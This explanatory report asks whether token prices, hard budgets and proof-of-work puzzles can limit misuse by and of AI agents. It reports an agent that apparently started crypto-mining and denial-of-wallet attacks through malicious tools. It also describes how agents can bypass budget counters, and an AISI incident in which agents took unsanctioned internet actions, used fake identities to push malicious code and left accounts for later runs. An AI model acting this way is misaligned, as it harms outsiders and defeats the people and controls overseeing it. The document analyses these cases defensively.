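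Matching times and tool calls show that the agent's actions started the mining, but not that it understood what mining was for, planned to acquire money or would have spent it. The paper calls these actions instrumental side effects of tool use under reinforcement learning, which could suggest that the agent wanted resources to help it reach some goal. But an agent that runs a lot of code might also copy a mining script from its training data, or install a package in which someone else had hidden a miner. The paper doesn't include enough of the logs for an outsider to choose between these explanations, and it doesn't report how much the agent mined or where the proceeds went.

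Intent makes little difference to whether price works as a barrier, however. The operator's chips did work that the operator didn't want, and a higher price for computing would only have increased the loss. The first warning came from a firewall rather than a bill, and because the project had already reserved the chips, the mining may not have produced any new charge.

If the agent had been able to keep and spend the coins, it could have bought inference outside its operator's account and budget. Nothing in the paper suggests that ROME did this.

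### When the bill is the attack

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an outsider makes a company's AI system use far more inference than its work requires in order to waste the company's money. The name adapts "denial of service", an attack that floods a computer with requests until it can't serve honest users.

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a version that works through the tools an agent uses. Agents often rely on tools that someone else runs, such as a search service or a database. The attacker controlled one of these tools but could not change the model, the agent program or the user's request. The altered tool led the agent through a long, wordy series of calls before giving it the right answer. In most cases the user still got a correct result, and the only sign of a problem was a higher bill.

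The experiment covered six models and 464 requests from two benchmarks, and it used a simulator, not a live system. Output rose most for Mistral Large, from an average of 87 tokens per request to 57,255, or 658 times as many. The smallest increase was about 66-fold. Filters and monitoring models designed to catch suspicious behaviour flagged less than 3 percent of the attacks. The attack also roughly halved the speed of other jobs running on the same hardware.

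The 658-fold figure overstates the harm because the starting point was so low. At Opus 5.5's output price of $20 per million tokens, 57,255 tokens cost $1.15. The attacker would have to affect about 87,000 requests to cost a victim $100,000, not counting the extra input. A popular tool might well handle that many requests, but they would be spread over all its users. The tested requests were also simple and needed only one tool, so the ratio might be much smaller for an agent on a long job, which uses many more tokens even without an attack.

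A token budget limits the damage but doesn't prevent the attack. When Zhou and colleagues capped the tokens or tool calls in each session, the attack still worked on most models and used as much of the allowance as possible.

Someone with a stolen account can run up the bill more directly. CrowdStrike calls this cost harvesting. Shivam reports that CrowdStrike saw it more often over the past year than any other technique for damaging AI systems. The attacker might be a competitor, an extortionist or someone with a grudge.

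A higher token price makes these attacks worse. An attacker ordinarily pays the inference cost *C*, but here the victim pays it, and that expense is the harm the attacker is trying to cause. If a provider doubles its prices to discourage hackers, every wasted token costs the victim twice as much.

### Stolen access runs out

An attacker who relies on stolen inference can still lose access to it. In another post, Okta says that some AI providers detect the abuse, log the affected users out and remove their payment cards. Duggan notes that the reseller with the $60 plan has had to announce outages to its customers. An attacker who loses access halfway through a long intrusion may lose progress, or leave traces on the target's network without achieving anything.

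For a thief, *W* in the test from the first section is the inference he can use before the owner or the provider shuts down the account. At $100,000 a day, he can use $1 million of inference in ten days. If the owner notices within an hour, the thief gets about $4,200 of inference, still enough for nine of the $425 attempts.

A jump in spending can reveal the theft, but many providers bill periodically, so a victim who waits for the bill may learn of it weeks late. Unit 42 says thieves who take over a privileged account can also remove its spending limits and turn off its alerts. It has handled cases in which a resale gateway was using a key within minutes of its exposure, and the charges neared $1 million before anyone stopped them.

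In March 2026 a thief took one of METR's API keys from a researcher's badly secured server and used it for three weeks. The tokens would have cost $600,000, but the model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR had no bill to monitor and no natural limit on its spending. At the time, it also couldn't set a limit on that kind of key. Its staff were used to very large test runs and spurious error messages, but they eventually realised that the extra usage didn't belong to any of their tests. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can.

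A billing record also does little to identify the attacker. It can show which key the thief used, when, and how much, but a resale gateway hides the customers behind it. According to research by the security company Team Cymru, more than 10,000 such servers mask malicious AI activity from China (Cimpanu, 2026, *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*). The company that receives the bill is usually not the one the agent attacks, so it may close the account without learning that the account helped someone break in elsewhere.

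### What rising account prices suggest

SecurityBrief US reports that Google found the average price of AI accounts in criminal markets more than doubled in 2026, while demand rose sharply. The higher price suggests that thieves can't steal accounts as fast as other criminals want them.

When inference is scarce, a thief who uses stolen tokens gives up the money he could have made by selling them. If $10,000 of stolen inference would sell for half its list price, using it for his own attack costs him $5,000 in lost sales. But this only holds if he can find buyers before the account closes. Tokens he can't sell by then would otherwise go to waste, so he might as well use them on targets that would never justify the normal price.

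The doubling is weaker evidence than it appears, because an account may cost more now that it gives access to a better model or a larger allowance, in which case the price of a given amount of hacking could have stayed level or fallen. Even if the price of stolen inference did double, that would delay an attack by only four or five months at the usual rate of price decline. Resellers also can't charge much more than the official price, because customers could open their own accounts instead.

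A criminal who buys stolen access therefore still faces some of the price barrier. He pays perhaps half the list price, or a tenth, and accepts the risk of outages and substituted models. That cost can still matter for a mass attack that needs thousands of runs, and somebody will probably notice usage that large. A targeted attack may need only a few runs. Nine attempts at $425 each come to $3,825, which would ruin the Mexican developers' monthly budget but might be mistaken for a busy week's usage at a company that spends $100,000 a month on AI.

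## Can an operator contain its own agent with a hard token budget?

An operator controls its agent's account, so a token budget can cut the agent off automatically. This is reliable only if the budget is a hard limit, meaning no call can push total use past it. Many current limits aren't hard, and even a hard one prevents only some kinds of harm.

### Reserve first, spend afterwards

Nobody knows exactly what a call will cost until it ends, because the model decides how much to write. A hard limit therefore has to allow for the most the call could cost:

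1. Count the tokens in the prompt and add the longest output that the provider will let the call produce.
2. If the sum is more than what remains of the budget, refuse the call. Otherwise, set that amount aside.
3. Run the call.
4. Deduct what the call really used and return the rest to the budget.

Suppose an agent has 200,000 tokens left, its next prompt is 118,000 tokens long, and the provider limits output to 16,000. The program reserves 134,000 tokens for the call. The model writes only 500, so the call uses 118,500 and leaves 81,500. The next prompt is 120,000 tokens long, so that call could use 136,000. The program refuses it because that is more than the agent has left.

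Like an alert, many tools sold as limits would have let that call run. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) gave five common agent set-ups a cap of two cents and a task that made the agent retry repeatedly. All five overspent in each of 30 runs. Three of them limited the number of steps or turns, which is a poor proxy for cost, and the other two tracked spending but checked it after each call. A program that reserved the worst-case cost before each call never overspent. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so they show how overspending can happen but not how often it does. Khan also tried the reserving program in 160 more varied runs and found no overspending.

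Reserving depends on the provider to enforce the output limit and report usage honestly. Reasoning models can break the first assumption, because providers may bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit doesn't cover. For those models, Khan recommends the provider's own reasoning limits as the main control. A cancelled call can also end without a final usage count, so it is safest to keep the reservation until the call's cost is known.

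### Sub-agents must share one budget

An agent that can start sub-agents can multiply its budget by accident. Microsoft found this bug in its own test system, where a research agent handed its findings to a summarising agent. Each kept its own count against a $2 cap, so together they could spend $4 while every check passed. Microsoft fixed it by moving the count into one shared ledger. With separate counts, the thousand sub-agents that Claude Fable 5.2 has coordinated in tests could spend $2,000 under a $2 cap.

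A shared count also fails if several agents check it at the same moment. Khan gave three sub-agents a joint budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. A call cost 23 units. All three checked the budget before any of them had recorded its spending, so all three went ahead and spent 69. This happened in all 30 trials. Khan then tried safer arrangements that reserved 31 units per call:

| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Budget | Calls allowed | Units spent |
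|---|---|---|---|
| One count, checked at the same time | 60 | 3 | 69 |
| One count, checked and reserved in turn | 60 | 1 | 23 |
| Split equally in advance | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Split equally in advance | 100 | 3 | 69 |

Having the sub-agents take turns kept spending within the budget but allowed only one call, although two would have fit. Splitting the 60 units equally among three sub-agents gave each one 20, too few to reserve anything.

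Khan's own design makes the budget a special type of value in the programming language Rust. A program can spend the budget or divide it among sub-agents, but the compiler rejects code that copies it or uses it after giving it away. A correctly written shared counter protects the budget just as well, but the special type helps when a programmer forgets to make the sub-agents take turns. For a single agent, a four-line counter in Python did equally well.

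When agents run in separate processes, Microsoft's system normally reads a local copy of the count and corrects the shared ledger after the call. This is fast, but the local copy can be out of date. An operator who wants a hard limit has to choose the strict setting, which is somewhat slower because it checks the shared ledger before every call.

### Sixty-three accidents

Khan also collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overspending, from 21 open-source agent projects between 2023 and 2026. Another 47 entries record missing or broken budget features without a confirmed loss. These are the causes across all 110 entries:

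| Cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 |
| Costs that the software miscounted or failed to show | 22 |
| Prompts that kept growing | 13 |
| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No working budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to sub-agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

The counts for each cause are rough, because a second person who sorted the same entries agreed only moderately with the first. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. One user of Claude Code spent $235 in four days when the program got stuck summarising its own history. In another case, a component meant to observe an agent used as many as 2 million tokens in a single call.

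Khan found no case in which software stopped an overrun before any user had paid for it. But a catalogue of reported overruns would seldom include such a case, since few people report a problem that cost them nothing. For the same reason, the catalogue can't show how common overruns are. Khan did find similar problems in 12 of 20 popular projects chosen without searching for cost complaints.

In these accidents, none of the agents was trying to get around its limit. Khan states that the typed budget is "not an adversarial defense". Code outside the protected program can create a new budget or call the provider directly, and carefully written inputs can make a call cost more than its estimate.

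### The agent must not hold the keys

If the token counter and the API key are on the computer where a coding agent runs commands, the agent can edit the counter or write a second program that calls the model and bypasses the counter. It might do so because it treats a "budget exceeded" message as another error to fix.

AWS therefore recommends enforcing budgets at a gateway that every call must pass through, so that no prompt can switch them off. Limits set by the provider are even harder for the agent to reach, but they usually cover a whole account and can't add up spending across providers.

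*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete gateway design. Before work begins, a trusted program called the Host divides a job into subtasks and fixes which tools the agent may use for each. Each subtask gets one token allowance, based on what similar work used in honest runs. Retrying, restarting or renaming a subtask doesn't renew the allowance. The gateway holds the credentials for all models and tools, and the Host checks whether a subtask is finished using the company's own records instead of the agent's report.

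If a subtask runs out of tokens, the Host can resume it using a recovery pool, which contains 10 percent of the job's total budget. The pool allows at most three attempts per job and never refills. Without that rule, an attacker could keep getting more tokens by causing failures.

Chen and colleagues tested the design on 127 customer-service and similar tasks against denial-of-wallet attacks, which trick an agent into wasting tokens. Without an attack, the design hardly changed success rates or token use. These are the results for the strongest version of each attack on the model Qwen3.8-Flash:

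| Attack | Tokens without the defence | Tokens with it | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text added to the prompt up to four times | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| One huge tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The defence kept use near 200,000 tokens in all three cases, slightly more than an average job used without an attack, so it saved the most tokens where the attack would otherwise have used the most.

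Chen and colleagues assumed an honest agent and an attacker who couldn't touch the Host or the gateway, so they didn't test an agent that used its allowance to pursue its own ends. Against such an agent, the fixed list of tools would probably help more than the allowance, because the list applies from the first call.

### When a cap can prevent a harm

Let *L* be the most tokens that any legitimate job needs, *H* the fewest tokens with which the agent could cause a particular harm, and *B* the budget. Every legitimate job can finish if *B* is at least *L*. The agent can't cause the harm if *B* is below *H*. A cap achieves both only when

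*L* ≤ *B* < *H*

and such a cap exists only if *L* is smaller than *H*. If the harm needs no more tokens than the longest legitimate job, any cap that lets all the honest work finish also leaves room for the harm.

Reservations raise both quantities slightly, because a job needs room for the worst case of each call as well as for what it has already spent. If call *j* uses *c*ⱼ tokens and reserves *q*ⱼ, the budget has to be at least the largest value of

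*c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ⱼ₋₁ + *q*ⱼ

over all the calls in the job. The invented 50-step job from the first section uses 3,475,000 tokens. With a 16,000-token output limit, it needs a budget of 3,490,500. The difference matters more for a small job. A single call that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 500 needs a budget of 36,000.

The condition gives different answers for different harms:

| Harm | Fewest tokens needed | Can a cap rule it out? |
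|---|---|---|
| Deleting a database with one command | One call | No |
| Sending a message to the wrong person | The same as for the right person | No |
| A long search for a software flaw | Perhaps tens of millions | Yes, if the agent's ordinary jobs are short |
| Harm spread over 1,000 runs | A small share in each run | Seldom |

The model only has to write a short command to delete a database, and the tool that runs it uses no tokens. With a 20,000-token prompt and 500 tokens of output, the call costs about 11 cents at Opus 5.5's prices. A cap low enough to block that call would also block the first step of any legitimate task with the same prompt.

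Sending a confidential contract to the wrong client takes the same number of tokens as sending it to the right one. To prevent the mistake, software has to check the address or a person has to confirm it.

A token cap can work against an attack that requires a long search. Suppose a company runs a customer-service agent and fears that it might take over the company's network. In Chen and colleagues' tests, jobs averaged about 180,000 tokens, or 277,000 in the most demanding category. Suppose the company's longest legitimate job takes 1 million. As of July, no model had completed AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, with a budget below 30 million tokens. If taking over the company's network were about as hard, a cap of 2 million tokens would allow twice what the longest legitimate job needs but only a fifteenth of that 30 million.

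Unlike a price barrier, this cap would hold if token prices fell, but more efficient models would weaken it. In Epoch AI's comparison of two OpenAI models, the tokens needed for the same mathematics score fell from 43 million to 5 million in eight months. If hacking followed the same trend, a takeover that needs 30 million tokens today would need 2 million in about ten months. But the company has some control over this because it chooses its agent's model. *H* falls when the company upgrades the model, and the company can then measure its ordinary jobs again and lower the cap.

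The same cap wouldn't suit a coding agent. The 99th-percentile session in Zhu and colleagues' data cost $178. At the 85 cents per million tokens that AISI paid for long runs on Opus, that is about 200 million tokens, far more than a takeover requires. If a company uses an agent to find flaws in its own software, searching for flaws is the agent's legitimate job, so no cap can separate that work from an attack.

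An agent can also get past a per-run cap by spreading the work over many runs, if it can leave a file or a password for the next run to find. A takeover that needs 30 million tokens would use only 30,000 per run over 1,000 runs, a sixth of what the average customer-service job uses. The operator could give all the runs one shared budget, but 167 average jobs also use 30 million tokens, so a budget large enough for more jobs than that can't rule out the takeover. Some harms don't even need the runs to cooperate, such as 1,000 runs each leaking a different customer's address.

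### AISI's agents acted against real people

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes agents that harmed no one but tried things that could have. AISI ran seven models on two simulated company networks, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

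In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It found no evidence of real-world harm and couldn't tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

The incident report gives no token counts for the runs or the 19 actions. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* reports over 212,000 messages across the 122 runs, or about 1,700 per run. If the model wrote half of them and used about 120,000 tokens per step, the median in Zhu and colleagues' coding sessions, an average run used about 100 million tokens. This is only a rough estimate, and the ten runs in question may have been longer or shorter than average.

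The individual actions probably took far fewer tokens. An agent can send an email or post a comment in a few steps, and even ten steps at 120,000 tokens each come to 1.2 million tokens, or about 33 cents at Opus 5.5's prices. That fits easily within an ordinary coding budget. The legitimate task, taking over a simulated network, may well have needed tens of millions of tokens. *L* was therefore far above *H*, and a cap low enough to prevent a deceptive email would have made the test impossible.

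A lower cap might still have stopped an agent while it was trying permitted routes, before it turned to deception. AISI says the agents kept looking for a way through a hard task, and a configuration error made some runs look impossible to complete by legitimate means. The incident report doesn't give the number of tokens the agents had used when the unsanctioned actions began, so the effect of a lower cap remains a guess.

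A cap would more certainly have shortened the campaign. Willison (2026) reproduces a timeline from AISI's technical report in which the most serious sequence lasts 34.5 hours. The agent continued even after someone publicly warned that its code was malicious. If the agent used 100 million tokens at a steady rate over those 34.5 hours, a cap of 25 million would have stopped it in less than nine.

A token budget for each run would not have fully contained the agents, because one agent left accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used. Each of those later runs began with a full budget and some of the work already done.

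AISI noticed the incident three days after the unsanctioned actions began, when its network monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity service. AISI plans to control internet access more tightly, monitor tests as they run, and design tests on the assumption that an agent may exceed its task, but its planned changes do not include a smaller token budget.

### Limiting the scale and noticing the unusual

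A cap that can't prevent a harm can still limit how often the agent repeats it. In the invented 50-step job, *T* steps use 1,000*T*² + 19,500*T* tokens. Allowing for the reservations, a budget of 3,490,500 tokens covers all 50 steps, and a budget of 1 million covers 23. If the agent sends a confidential file to one wrong customer per step, the smaller budget limits the leak to 23 customers.

But the agent could also send the file to a mailing list of 10,000 people in one step. AWS recommends a separate limit on tool calls, and Chen and colleagues allowed at most 400 tool calls and 35 minutes per job, but neither limit would stop that single message. The operator would also need to limit the number of recipients.

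AWS also recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. The daily budget is the most important for limiting harm spread over many runs, though it must be large enough for a busy day of legitimate work.

Token use can also serve as an alarm. Microsoft's ledger records which agent and which call used the tokens, so staff can trace a run that used unusually many to the step where it went wrong. The alarm works best with a separate threshold for each kind of job. Average use in Chen and colleagues' five categories ranged from 6,100 to 277,000 tokens, so under a single threshold suited to the largest category, a job in the smallest could use 40 times its normal amount without setting off the alarm.

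Most alarms will be false. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day and checks the most expensive 1 percent. If one run a day is harmful and has an even chance of being in that group, staff will check 100 runs a day to find one harmful run every two days, on average. They will miss any harmful run that uses few tokens. Spending is therefore most useful alongside other signals, such as unusual network traffic or the use of a tool that the job shouldn't need.

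### How much useful work does a tight cap cost?

Hard limits also stop legitimate jobs, but saving finished work and keeping a small reserve can recover much of what would be lost. Chen and colleagues found that when the system abandoned interrupted subtasks, agents completed 21, 23 and 31 percent of tasks under the three attacks. With the recovery pool, agents completed 58, 64 and 55 percent and used less than 40 percent of the pool.

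Microsoft tries to avoid stopping the agent. When a run has spent about 80 percent of its budget, the system switches to a cheaper model and prompts the agent to answer with the information it already has. In 27 trials, this and the system's other controls cut the average cost from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents and raised the share of runs that finished within the cap from 67 to 96 percent. That share does not measure quality, however, because an agent that gives a poor answer early also finishes within the cap.

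Cautious reservations also leave some of the budget unspent. In one of Khan's tests, a program with a five-cent cap completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 after spending four cents. At the average cost per task, five cents would have paid for 27. More accurate estimates would reduce the unspent amount, but getting them from the provider's token counter added between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds per call.

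An operator can also let a person extend the budget when a job reaches the cap. If a company runs 1,000 jobs a day and sets the cap so that 1 percent reach it, someone has to review ten jobs a day, which takes 50 minutes at five minutes each. If 10 percent reach it, the reviews take more than eight hours, and a tired reviewer will probably start approving everything.

The right cap depends on whether *L* is smaller than *H*. For the customer-service agent, any cap between 1 million and 30 million tokens lets the agent finish its legitimate work but prevents the takeover, so the company can set the cap well above what the work needs. For an agent that can delete a database in one call, a tighter cap would block useful work without preventing the deletion. The company would do better to remove the agent's permission to delete the database.

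## What happened when senders were made to pay in computation?

A company can cap its own agent, but the people who receive that agent's emails or web requests can't. They can only refuse the requests or set a condition for accepting them. Long before AI agents existed, email researchers proposed requiring senders to do some computation, and website owners have since tried it. Under this scheme, called proof of work, the sender's machine has to show that it has done the computation before the recipient accepts its request. The recipient decides how much computation each request requires, whereas no defender controls the price of inference.

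### A stamp paid for in processor time

The idea dates from 1992, when Dwork and Naor proposed in *Pricing via processing or combatting junk mail* that anyone sending an email should first compute a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function. One candidate was a square root modulo a large prime, which takes many multiplications to find but only one to check. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice a few seconds of work, but someone writing to ten million strangers would have to repeat it for each one.

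Adam Back invented a similar scheme, Hashcash, in 1997 without knowing of theirs. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. To send an email, the sender's computer does the following:

1. It writes down the recipient's address, the time and a number.
2. It computes the hash of that text.
3. If the first *k* bits of the hash are all zero, it attaches the text to the email. If not, it changes the number and tries again.

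*What is proof-of-work?* (2018) explains that each trial succeeds with probability 1/2ᵏ, so the sender needs about 2ᵏ trials on average to find a suitable number, while the recipient checks it with one hash. With *k* = 20, the sender computes about a million hashes. Adding one bit doubles the sender's work and leaves the recipient's unchanged. The address prevents a spammer from reusing one solution for many recipients, and the time lets a recipient reject old solutions. By chance, about one email in 20 takes more than three times the average number of trials.

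### No single price stopped spam and spared honest senders

In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton used real prices and sending rates to try to determine how large *k* should be.

The first case is a spammer who buys his own computers. Hardware, electricity and a connection cost about $1 a day for each machine. Advertisers paid spammers about 0.005 cents per email, so a machine had to send 20,000 emails a day to break even. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that took more than about 4.3 seconds per email would make him lose money.

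But spammers could raise their prices if spam became scarcer. They had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and advertisers could still afford that. About three recipients in 100,000 bought something, so an advertiser would need a profit of $33 per sale to cover the emails, and some were selling medicines for $59.95 that cost $2.50 to make. At 0.1 cents per email, a spammer could cover a machine's costs and earn a modest wage by sending 2,000 emails a day. To limit a machine to that number, each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds.

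A spammer who hijacks other people's computers doesn't pay for them, so the puzzle can only limit how many emails those computers send. People were sending about 25 billion legitimate emails a day. Keeping spam from a million hijacked machines to 1 percent of that would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, so each email would need a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve.

The average honest machine sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists. At 346 seconds each, those emails would take 5.8 hours of computation. Many people sent far more than the average, as the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider showed:

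| Puzzle time | Limit per machine per day | Customers over a daily limit | Customers over an hourly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 seconds | 2,000, or about 500 on a slow machine | 0.62% | 5% |
| 346 seconds | 250 | 1.56% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because a spammer's machine can solve puzzles all night, while many people turn on their computers shortly before sending a message. Slow machines add to the problem, since ordinary puzzles that took ten seconds on a fast PC could take an hour on a handheld computer. Puzzles that depend on memory narrowed the gap to a factor of about four, but a spammer would still buy the fast machines.

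The stricter limit was only about four times what the average honest machine sent, and Laurie and Clayton wanted a gap of many orders of magnitude between the limit and honest use. Cutting spam further, to one email in a thousand, would require limiting each hijacked machine to 25 emails a day, fewer than the average honest machine sent.

The figure of one million hijacked machines was a guess based on virus infections, and better security would have allowed an easier puzzle. Back also objected that people should have to solve a puzzle only when they first write to someone. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, accepted that this might change the calculation but said it would add a lot of complexity.

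### Charging suspicious senders more

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, agreed that requiring the same amount of computation from every sender would fail, but proposed basing the amount on the sender's reputation. In their simpler version, a new internet address must spend 350 seconds of computation on each of its first 14 emails. If a spam filter flags none of them, the requirement drops to 10 seconds per email. If an email is flagged, the requirement returns to 350 seconds until the sender has sent another 14 without a flag.

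If *f* is the probability that the filter flags an email, the average price in seconds is

350 − 340(1 − *f*)¹⁴

because a sender pays 10 seconds only when the last 14 emails have all passed. With a filter that caught 99 percent of spam and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest email, Liu and Camp's simulation gave average prices of about 349 seconds for spammers and 52 for honest senders. The formula gives nearly the same figures. An honest machine that sends 60 emails a day would spend 52 minutes on puzzles instead of 5.8 hours.

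This answers Laurie and Clayton's main objection, but most of the reduction in spam comes from the filter. A filter that catches 99 percent of spam already cuts delivered spam by a factor of 100 without any puzzle. The puzzle slows down the sender, which further limits how much of the remaining 1 percent gets through.

### Twenty-eight sales from 348 million emails

Neither side knew how much a spam email earned. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured this in *Spamalytics* by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its messages to lead to their own copy of the advertised website. Their experiment covered almost 500 million messages in three campaigns, according to CircleID (2008).

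The largest campaign sent 348 million emails for an online pharmacy. 28 people tried to buy something, and their orders came to about $2,730. That is one sale for every 12.5 million emails. Buytaert's *Spamalytics* cites a BBC report for this rate and for an estimate that large spam networks took in more than $3.5 million a year. The sample is small and comes from one botnet, but even a tenfold error would leave the income per email tiny.

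Each spam email earned about 0.0008 cents, before the cost of the goods. On Laurie and Clayton's figures, a spammer who paid $1 a day for a machine would have had to send 127,000 of these emails a day to cover its cost. A puzzle that took 0.7 seconds per email would have made the spam unprofitable, and honest users would barely have noticed it.

Storm's operators, however, used other people's machines. If a 346-second puzzle had limited each machine to 250 emails a day, the machine would still have earned a fifth of a cent a day, at no cost to the spammer. Without a puzzle, at the 47,000 emails a day that Laurie and Clayton assumed, it would have earned 37 cents, so the puzzle would have cut the spammer's income by more than 99 percent. Proof of work can therefore limit how much spam stolen machines send, but it doesn't make each email unprofitable.

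### Anubis and the AI crawlers

Hashcash never became a standard part of email, but the idea returned in 2025 as a defence against crawlers, which are programs that download web pages in bulk. These crawlers were mostly collecting training data for AI models. Slashdot reports that Amazon's crawler repeatedly overwhelmed a code server run by the developer Xe Iaso. Blocking the crawlers failed because they were disguised as ordinary browsers and kept changing addresses. Iaso then wrote Anubis, a program that makes each visitor's browser solve a puzzle before it can reach a website.

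Anubis sends the browser a challenge string. The browser tries one number after another until the hash of the string and the number begins with *d* hexadecimal zeros. This takes about 16ᵈ trials, or 65,536 at the usual difficulty of 4. The browser then receives a cookie that lets it in without another puzzle, by default for a week.

In its notice to visitors, Techaro's *Making sure you're not a bot!*, Iaso's company argues that one visitor can ignore the extra work, while a mass scraper will find that it adds up. Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, did the sum. Ormandy, in *Anubis*, used the project's 11,508 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of protected websites. A crawler needs one solution per site per week:

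11,508 × 65,536 ≈ 754 million hashes

Google's small free virtual machine computed about 2.1 million hashes a second, so it would need six minutes to do the work for a week's access to every site using Anubis. He estimated that this would cost approximately $0, and thought the bill would stay below a cent a month until several million sites had installed Anubis.

His calculation assumes that the crawler can keep its cookies. A crawler that keeps switching addresses may have to solve many more puzzles, but each one is still cheap. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, made rough estimates of the time per puzzle:

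| Difficulty | Average hashes | Compiled program | Browser | Wait that a person notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 65,536 | 1.3 milliseconds | 130 milliseconds | 1 to 5 seconds |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 20 milliseconds | 2 seconds | 5 to 15 seconds |

An honest visitor with a browser waits about 100 times as long per puzzle as a crawler with an efficient program. Visitors with old phones wait even longer, and those whose software can't run JavaScript can't get in. Zakaria calls this a regressive tax.

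### Bots learned to solve the puzzles

The best record of what happened next comes from kernel.org, which hosts the source code of the Linux operating system. In *Creepy crawlies*, its administrator, Ryabitsev (2026), writes that the bots gave up immediately when he installed Anubis, but a few months later they were solving its challenges at difficulty 4. He raised the difficulty to 5, which made phones uncomfortably warm and kept the bots out for only a few more months. Posting as Ryabitsev-Prime, he wrote that difficulty 6 would leave the site usable only to "extremely patient people". One user replied that his laptop had once taken over three minutes to get in.

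By late August 2026, the site was receiving about 6 million requests a day for random pieces of old code. Anubis stopped 66 percent of them, but 33 percent came with a solved puzzle. Ryabitsev estimates that only about 2 percent of the traffic is legitimate, but nobody can be certain because the bots imitate ordinary browsers. Earlier that month, during a wave of about 40,000 requests a minute, Ryabitsev-Prime reported stopping only about 45 percent.

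If each of those 2 million daily requests from successful bots needed its own solution at difficulty 5, one machine could solve a day's worth in about half a day at Zakaria's 20 milliseconds per solution. Meanwhile, preparing pages for scrapers fully occupied 14 to 16 of kernel.org's 90 processor cores. At that solving speed, kernel.org was using far more computation to serve the scrapers than they needed to solve the puzzles. If the bots solved the puzzles in ordinary browsers, however, they would need about 48 machines running around the clock.

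These numbers suggest that the amount of computation wasn't what drove the bots away at first. A puzzle that takes almost no computation can still stop a crawler that has no code to solve it, until someone adds that code. The second lull is harder to explain this way, because a bot that can solve difficulty 4 needs no new code for difficulty 5. Perhaps those bots were running slow browsers or giving up after a fixed time.

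The crawlers also sent requests through millions of home and mobile connections, some of them via apps on people's televisions, and each address made four or five requests before disappearing. Commenters on Ryabitsev-Prime's post suspected that the televisions only passed on the traffic and that servers elsewhere solved the puzzles. If so, the crawlers' operators used strangers' addresses but paid for the computation, the cheap part, themselves.

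Iaso described Anubis in *I hate compilers* (June 2026) as an "impossible balance" between the needs of visitors, administrators and developers. That September, Iaso announced the next version in *It took a year to ship WebAssembly in Anubis*. It adds an optional puzzle that needs a lot of memory as well as processing, which should reduce the advantage of specialised programs running on graphics chips. Administrators can also reserve the puzzle for visitors who look moderately suspicious, much as Liu and Camp proposed requiring more computation from doubtful senders.

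Kernel.org holds 922 copies of the main Linux code, each with about 1.48 million recorded changes, which gives crawlers more than a billion pages to request. Ryabitsev is also turning off features to reduce that number and blocking anonymous visitors from some of the features that use the most computation. This saves computation whether or not the crawlers can solve the puzzle, but it takes useful functions away from honest visitors.

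### Bitcoin pays for its protection continuously

Bitcoin is the best-known lasting use of proof of work. It records payments without a bank. Computers called miners compete to add each new block of payments by searching for a hash below a target, essentially the Hashcash puzzle, and the winner receives new coins and fees. An attacker who controls more computing power than all the honest miners together can rewrite recent payments, for example by selling coins, collecting the money, and then erasing the transfer.

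In 2018 the economist Eric Budish worked out what it takes to make such an attack unprofitable. Let *P* be the reward for a block. Miners keep joining until their total spending per block is about *P*, because until then there is profit to be made. An attacker has to match that spending for the duration of the attack. If the attack costs him as much as *α* blocks of honest mining, and he gains *V*, the system is safe only when

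*αP* > *V*, or *P* > *V*/*α*

Miners receive the reward about every ten minutes, whether or not anyone attacks, while an attacker gains *V* only once. The cost of protection grows in proportion to the value at stake. If an attack costs as much as ten blocks of mining, deterring someone who could gain $1 million requires paying miners $100,000 per block, or about $5.3 billion a year. Deterring someone who could gain $10 million requires about $53 billion a year.

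Budish noted an exception for Bitcoin, whose miners use chips that are good for little else. If an attack destroyed confidence in Bitcoin, an attacker who owned such chips would lose most of their value, and that loss could deter the attack even when the running payments are too small to do so. The chips that run AI models offer no such protection, because an attacker can rent them briefly and their owner can then rent them to someone else.

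The same arithmetic applies to a mailbox that requires proof of work from agents. If a fraudulent message earns 50 cents on average, the puzzle has to cost the sender at least 50 cents. A company that receives 1,000 legitimate messages a day would then make its customers pay $500 a day in total, even if no fraudster ever wrote. Breunig's comparison of cybersecurity to proof of work doesn't extend to this recurring cost, because repairing a software flaw costs money once and can keep out every later attacker who would have used it.

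### How much does a bulk message earn an agent?

An agent uses computation to compose every message, even when nobody requires it to solve a puzzle. A 150-word email is about 200 tokens, which cost 0.4 cents to generate with Opus 5.5 and 0.01 cents with GLM-5.3-Flash, excluding the prompt. Storm's pharmacy emails earned 0.0008 cents each, so writing one with even the cheaper model would have cost about 13 times what it earned.

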